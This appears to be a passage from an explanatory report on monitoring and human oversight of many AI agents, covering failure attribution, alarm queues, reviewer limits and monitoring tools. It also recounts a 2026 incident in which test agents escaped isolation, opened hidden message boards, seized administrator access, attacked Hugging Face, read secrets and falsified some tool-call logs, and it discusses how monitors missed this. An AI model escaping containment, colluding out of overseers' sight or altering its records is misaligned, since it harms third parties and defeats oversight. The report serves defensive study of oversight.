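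Their own method, DeFA, had the best results among the 2026 methods compared here. It records how later steps use earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) needs less computation. It starts from the final result and follows hand-offs and repeated values backwards. In the toner run, this would show that €184 appears at steps 7 and 8 but not earlier. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA named the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 46.2%, using about 11,000 tokens per run.

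AgenTracer (2025) trains a model to read the trace of a failed run, name the decisive step and give its reasoning, instead of relying on prompts. According to Deng and colleagues, the training examples came from replaying failed runs with changes and adding faults to other runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the resulting model as a version of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, trained on 2,500 failures with labelled steps.

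The next table also includes *RecordRoute* (2026), in which Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words and parts of words and tested it on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with artificial faults. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the location of the error is certain.

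| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Original prompt with the whole trace, rerun by Deng and colleagues | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, with 156 steps on average | CoLFA, Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant, with full records | Agent that searches the trace, Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
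| TraceElephant, with full records | The same with replays, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, with inserted errors | RecordRoute, Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |

High accuracy on inserted errors is weak evidence of accuracy on natural ones. RecordRoute found the exact step in only 27% of natural failures from TraceElephant. It still found 87% of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro with the content words masked and the task descriptions removed. Inserting an error may therefore leave patterns in the text's form that a classifier can learn without understanding the mistake. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks it had not trained on, its overall accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 49.4% for always choosing the last step.

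Errors are also harder to locate in long runs. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA found the exact step in 55% of runs in the Who&When group that averaged nine steps, and in 29% in the group that averaged 52. On LongRCA, it came within five steps of the labelled error in 36% of runs and was off by 35 steps on average. An overseer who starts at the suggested step may still have to read many others to find the error.

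Attribution methods can locate the step that caused a failure more accurately when the records include the agents' inputs and a description of the system. When Chen and colleagues removed both, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They estimate that for at least 21% of Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Their main tests gave the attribution method the correct answer to the task, which an overseer usually lacks. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26%.

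Even people disagree about which step was decisive. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible.

The most anomalous step in a run is often not the one that caused the failure. *StepFinder* (2026) gives every step an anomaly score to find the root cause. In Duan and colleagues' tests on TraceElephant, it found the exact step in 11% of runs, compared with 9% for choosing a step at random.

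These benchmarks also contain only failures. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed and sets no limit on false alarms. A method that must always name a culprit will name one even after a false alarm, so a live version must be able to answer "none".

There is some evidence that attribution is useful despite these errors. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies would fix the runs.

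### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to a detector if it describes what produced the score, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The misleading explanation of the toner alarm is plausible because executors do retry orders and €184 is close to the limit. A faithful explanation may sound odd, for example if it highlights a comma, but it can reveal that the detector responds to the wrong things.

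An operator can test faithfulness by changing the input and recomputing the score:

- **Removal.** Replace the cited evidence with values from normal runs. If the text at step 7 contributed a typical −0.2 instead of 4.6, the score would fall from 6.5 to 1.7. The drop should be larger than for randomly chosen evidence of the same size.
- **Sufficiency.** Keep the cited evidence and make everything else typical. With only the text at step 7, the score is 4.3, which is below the threshold. An explanation that leaves out the time-out is therefore incomplete.
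- **Dependence on the detector.** Replace the detector's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it does not describe the detector.

Replacing a message with a typical one from a similar run is a better test than deleting it. Deletion may make the trace look abnormal for a new reason, and the score may rise even though the message caused the alarm. Both tests explain only the detector's behavior, not why the planner used an old price. Explaining that requires a replay or a record of what the planner read from memory.

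Using a language model to explain alarms is risky because its explanation can be plausible but wrong. A model that receives the trace and the fact of an alarm can't see the detector's calculation, so it looks for something suspicious and explains that. For example, LumiMAS has labeled attacks as hallucinations. AgentCheck describes automated judges as unreliable and therefore uses a language model's diagnosis only as a secondary signal.

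The operator can give the model that explains the alarm both the trace and a breakdown of the anomaly score, and require a step number and an exact quotation for every factual claim. An ordinary program can then check that each quotation appears in the cited step. The model should label anything else, such as "the price may come from memory", as a guess.

Deng and colleagues give an example of an explanation that a reader can check. Agents asked to count the films that two rankings had in common answered five instead of six. DeFA traced the error to step 16, where an agent left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison. The table that another agent had retrieved at step 12 lists the film in tenth place. A reader can confirm the mistake from those two records alone.

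An explanation can mislead even when its quotations are correct. The misleading explanation of the toner alarm, for example, could quote the time-out and the amount exactly. The score breakdown helps detect such omissions. If an explanation doesn't cite step 7, it leaves out the source of two-thirds of the score, and the monitor can reject it before it reaches the overseer.

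## How do people oversee large groups of agents in practice?

A good explanation helps only if an overseer has time to read it and can still act on it. With hundreds or thousands of agents, the operator has to decide which alarms people see and in what order, and who may stop the agents.

### Grouping and ranking alarms

If 40 agents read the same faulty price list, they may trigger 40 alarms within a minute. The system can group alarms by time, model version, shared tool, shared document or shared chain of messages, so that the overseer sees one incident. Each group should keep its individual alarms, because an unrelated fault can end up in the same group.

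The system then ranks the incidents. A simple rule is to multiply the probability that the alarm is real by the harm that a quick response could still prevent. A 90% chance that the planner is about to spend €184 at the wrong price gives an expected loss of about €166. A 2% chance that another agent is about to delete a database worth €100,000 gives €2,000, so the overseer should see the database alarm first.

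This rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the alarms given a 2% probability should turn out to be real. Severity ratings from language models may not be calibrated. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* lists a July 2026 evaluation in which 16 models rated coding agents' traces from 1 to 10. A badly ranked alarm can be as useless as a missed one. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, some alarms had too low a priority to reach the security team.

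### How many alarms can one person review?

A reviewer who needs three minutes per alarm can review at most 20 an hour. In practice the limit is lower, because alarms arrive at irregular times and some take longer to review. The next table uses the standard formula for a single queue with random arrivals and varying review times.

| Alarms per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
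|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

The queue grows without limit at 20 alarms an hour. Twelve an hour is a reasonable target for keeping the average wait below five minutes. Agents that share a model tend to trigger false alarms in bunches, which makes the waits longer than those in the table.

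This target determines the threshold. If 1,000 agents take 100,000 steps an hour, a limit of 12 alarms an hour allows a false-alarm rate of 0.012% per step. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 3.1 to 3.7 standard deviations above the normal mean, which would reduce detection from 90% to 76%. With one anomalous step an hour, about 6% of alarms would be real.

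Reviewing alarms in groups relaxes this limit. Suppose false alarms come in groups of five and each group takes five minutes to review. A reviewer who spends 60% of the time on reviews can then handle about seven groups, or 36 alarms, an hour. The alarm threshold can drop to 3.4 standard deviations, which raises the detection rate to 84%.

The operator can set the threshold at the score that 12 in 100,000 recorded normal steps exceed. With 100,000 recorded steps, that estimate rests on 12 cases and could easily be off by 30%. With a million steps, the typical error falls to about 9%.

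### What the overseer needs to see

| Screen | What it must show |
|---|---|
| Queue | One row per incident, with its severity, the number of agents, the time of the first alarm, whether it is still growing, and how long remains before the next irreversible step |
| Incident | The explanation with step numbers and exact quotations, the surrounding steps, normal behaviour for comparison, related alarms (including closed ones), and any gaps in the records |
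| Response | What each option would stop, which other agents depend on the affected one, who may decide, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Follow-up | Who decided what and why, whether the alarm was real, and any access or files the agents left behind |

No reviewer can respond in time to stop the toner order, so the system must automatically hold purchases and other irreversible steps when an alarm concerns them. The queue should show that the order is on hold, because the delay also causes problems.

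### Watching, pausing and stopping

The overseer can keep watching, pause one agent or stop the whole group. Watching preserves evidence and does not interrupt legitimate work, but it lets any harm continue. Watching suits alarms about reversible actions and should have a time limit, after which the incident returns to the queue.

Pausing makes sense when its cost is lower than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss it would prevent. If pausing the planner for ten minutes costs €5 and could prevent a €184 mistake, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 3%. If stopping 1,000 agents costs €5,000 and could prevent a €500,000 loss, the threshold is 1%. The overseer may therefore have to stop a group on evidence too weak to prove that something is wrong.

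Pausing one agent is enough if only that agent is at fault. If the agents share a faulty document, a stolen password or a plan, the others may continue without the paused agent. The overseer then has to stop the whole group, block the shared channel and withdraw the agents' access. Stopping the agents does not remove what they have already written to shared storage.

After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing software that ends a test if nobody responds.

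The rule makes pausing the default in unclear cases. But a responder who takes the full 30 minutes to investigate each severe alert can handle only two an hour, so the rule works only if such alerts are rare. If responders must pause legitimate work too often, they may also start to dismiss unclear alerts as false alarms.

### What experiments with human reviewers have found

The evidence below comes from medicine, simulated baggage screening and online decision tasks. People who supervise agents may behave differently, so operators should treat these results as reasons to run tests rather than as estimates of how those people will behave.

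**Alert fatigue.** *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

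Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed targets more often when the targets were rare (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). Participants looked for tools in cluttered images, as in baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. In the 12-alarm queue above, about one alarm in 17 is real. If reviewers dismissed 20% of the real ones, the overall detection rate would fall from 76% to 61%. Operators can measure how often reviewers dismiss real alarms by adding known faults to the queue, much as airports add artificial images of weapons to X-ray scans.

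**Over-reliance.** Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. A reviewer of agents who sees "benign" next to an alarm may similarly accept the label when it is wrong.

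**Explanations.** Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people answer questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and people who saw them were no more accurate than those who saw only the system's confidence.

Explanations can help if they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports maze experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer took much less effort than solving the maze. This supports giving overseers step numbers and exact quotations, which they can verify in seconds, rather than a general argument that the planner looks suspicious.

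The order of information also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system, for example by having them decide before seeing its suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. An incident screen could therefore show the evidence and have the overseer record a provisional judgement before seeing the monitor's verdict. This takes time, so it may be best reserved for serious incidents.

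### Tools in use in 2026

The tools differ mainly in whether they check an action before or after it happens. Most of the figures below come from the companies that make the tools.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works after the event. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyses logs separately from the agents' work, so it does not slow them down. It is a cascade with three layers:

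1. Statistical models and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
2. A reasoning step judges those sessions and writes an explanation.
3. A more detailed analysis examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

The categories include tool misuse, privilege abuse, endless loops, faults that spread between agents, and agents that abandon their role. Staff can search the results and track incidents in Google's security dashboard.

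Operators have to request access to Google's service and turn it on for each agent. It works only with agents that are built with Google's development kit and run on its platform, and the logs must include prompts and responses. Google describes the assessments as "near real-time" but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay in the overview. Because the analysis runs separately, an alarm may come only after a harmful action. The service is therefore better suited to finding patterns and investigating incidents than to stopping a single purchase.

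*Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes human attention as the bottleneck when a company moves from one agent to hundreds. Apollo Research launched Watcher in February 2026. Watcher's live version works alongside a coding agent, scores each action and can block it before it runs. A companion tool, Watcher Analyzer, shows managers problems across the organisation, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher*. Inc. Russia reports that Watcher is a cascade whose second stage can either ask a person for confirmation or block the action.

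The main justification for Watcher is approval fatigue, in which people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may approve a dangerous one without reading it. Apollo Research argues that fixed lists of allowed commands are not enough either, because a command's danger often depends on its context. The studies above make this argument plausible, but they do not show that Watcher solves the problem.

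Apollo Research claims in *Announcing Watcher Live* that its tool catches 93% of high-severity failures, with under 1% false positives on harmless tool calls, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. A false-positive rate just under 1% can suit an individual developer, who would get up to one needless interruption an hour from an agent that makes 100 tool calls an hour. But the same rate can overwhelm a central team that watches 1,000 such agents, because it could cause nearly 1,000 needless interruptions an hour, about 80 times as many as the reviewer above can handle.

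Docent, a tool from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, is designed for reading traces after a run. *Introducing Docent* (2025) describes how a user can ask a question about the agents' behaviour in ordinary language, and language models search a collection of traces and group similar results. This helps an investigator who does not yet know what to look for, but the models can miss cases or misdescribe them, so the user still has to read the original steps.

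Inc. Russia reports that the technology blogger Simon Willison relies more on detailed network logs than on AI monitors, because a malicious model might notice that another model is monitoring it and try to deceive the monitor. Zack Korman, who heads a monitoring company, instead considers models' written reasoning the most reliable sign of a problem. The July incident partly supports both positions.

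### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an environment without direct internet access and with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents got out and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

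OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives most of this timeline.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first request for help in a shared software service. | By about 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning of the internal network. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
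| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable, and a second alarm followed. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents reached the internet and set up new message boards. | OpenAI reports no response. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not detect the attack. |
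| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had broken in. | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity. | Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely. |

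The alarm on 19 July concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. It came more than eight days after agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. Between that alarm and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The June alarm is the clearest example of a failure in the response. It came two weeks before the attack, and responders identified both the test and the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

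Grouping the alarms of 27 June and 5 July might have helped. Both involved the same test and the same shared service, so a system that linked new alarms to closed ones could have shown them as one growing incident. This is an inference from the timeline, but OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it plans to define more clearly who must be involved and who can stop a test.

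Closing one channel in early July had limited effect, because agents opened another within about a day after the tests returned. On 19 July, agents from a different model found access material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. After that alarm, responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

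### Reading more than 70,000 messages

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. They had two main records:

- The message board contained about 1.2 million entries. Many were fragments of files, and the investigators reconstructed more than 70,000 separate messages and files from them.
- About 1,300 transcripts contained agents' actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

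One person would need about 580 hours to read 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each. A transcript of one million tokens would take about 50 hours to read, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore used agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

For each type of behaviour the investigators were looking for, such as deception or attempts to warn people, the model read every part of every transcript. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and random samples, and wrote reports. The investigators also read selected messages and passages themselves. They ran 12 such searches on the full set and spent about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

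The AI readers made serious mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the perspective of the agents they read about. One report did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously when it submitted harmful code under a harmless description. The readers produced over 1,000 pages of analysis, which people could not fully check either. METR found no specific case of deliberate deception but could not rule it out, especially since Sol had also taken part in the attack.

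The investigators also had to check whether the records were complete. Their first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, selected by a simple search for the message board's location. To test this set, METR had an agent look for the author of each of 100 random messages. The agent found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Overseers can use the same check to see whether an incident screen shows most of the agents involved.

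The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent had read the clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the known times were clustered, and one estimate in a sparse stretch was off by about nine hours. Recording the time of every step would have made these estimates unnecessary.

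METR found at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) in which agents had falsified the recorded commands or results of tool calls. These cases were small tests and easy to recognise, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, so there may be others. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding, although the two statements may concern different runs. Either way, an operator should keep a separate network activity log that agents cannot alter.

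### Which detectors might have responded?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In July, this kind of monitoring mainly covered the company's internal coding agents, not its research tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These experiments used known incidents, so they do not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary research. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these claims, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards.

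The rest of this comparison is inference from how the detectors work.

| Detector | What it might have responded to | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against contact between isolated agents | The first message that another agent read | The monitor would have to recognise the software service as a message channel. |
| CUSUM on the number of entries in the service | More than 1,000 messages within hours on 8 July | Messages since May could have become part of the baseline. |
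| Language-model monitor | Written statements that the attack was outside the task | Reading every run costs a lot, and agents falsified some records. |
| Sum of anomaly scores across agents | Hundreds of agents that turned to Hugging Face on 11 July | The alarm would come after the attack had begun. |
| Search for the agent least like the others | Probably little | More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack. |
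| Activation probe for collusion | Coordination between agents | The only related test was an imitation with four positive cases. |

The rule against contact looks most promising because the agents were supposed to work alone. The normal number of messages between them was zero, so the monitor would have needed no statistical baseline. But a communication graph built only from the official messaging tool would have shown nothing.

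METR also found that the agents often stated in their reasoning that they understood their actions to be outside the task. A monitor could have quoted these statements to an overseer, who would have needed little technical knowledge to recognise the problem. The next model may not state this as openly, since GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol.

Responders already had a correct alarm on 27 June, so a better detector would not have been enough by itself. If the alarm had counted as severe, OpenAI's new rule would probably have required them to pause the test, because they had established that the activity was real.

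### Hotlines for agents

None of the agents in METR's transcripts warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. According to one of METR's AI readers, the main reasons were that agents did not think reporting was part of their task or saw no way to do it. Some agents posted on the message board instead. One found a private key in a log and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

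*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper, proposed systems through which people and agents could report incidents. Multiplayer.it, an Italian news site, describes two later services. Greenblatt's AI Contact Hotline accepts reports as simple web requests, and an agent can put its message in the web address, so the hotline works in environments with very limited network access. Agenthotline.ai is for agents with fewer restrictions and accepts reports sent from the command line.

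A hotline gives agents a way to report, but they also need to be told that reporting is part of their job. Six agents in the transcripts may have considered sending a warning. Even if all six had sent one, fewer than 0.5% of the agents in the transcripts would have reported. A single early report could still have been valuable if somebody had read and believed it.

Agents can also be wrong, and an attacker could persuade them to send false reports. If 0.5% of 20,000 agents sent a false report, reviewers would need about five hours to check all 100 at three minutes each. The operator should therefore treat a report as another alarm, with its own place in the queue and links to the original steps. A report should not automatically stop other agents unless independent evidence supports it, or one faulty agent could shut down the group.

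### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not set a maximum number of alarms per reviewer or a time limit for responding, so a company has to show that its own arrangements work.

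These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A toner-ordering system would probably not count as high-risk.
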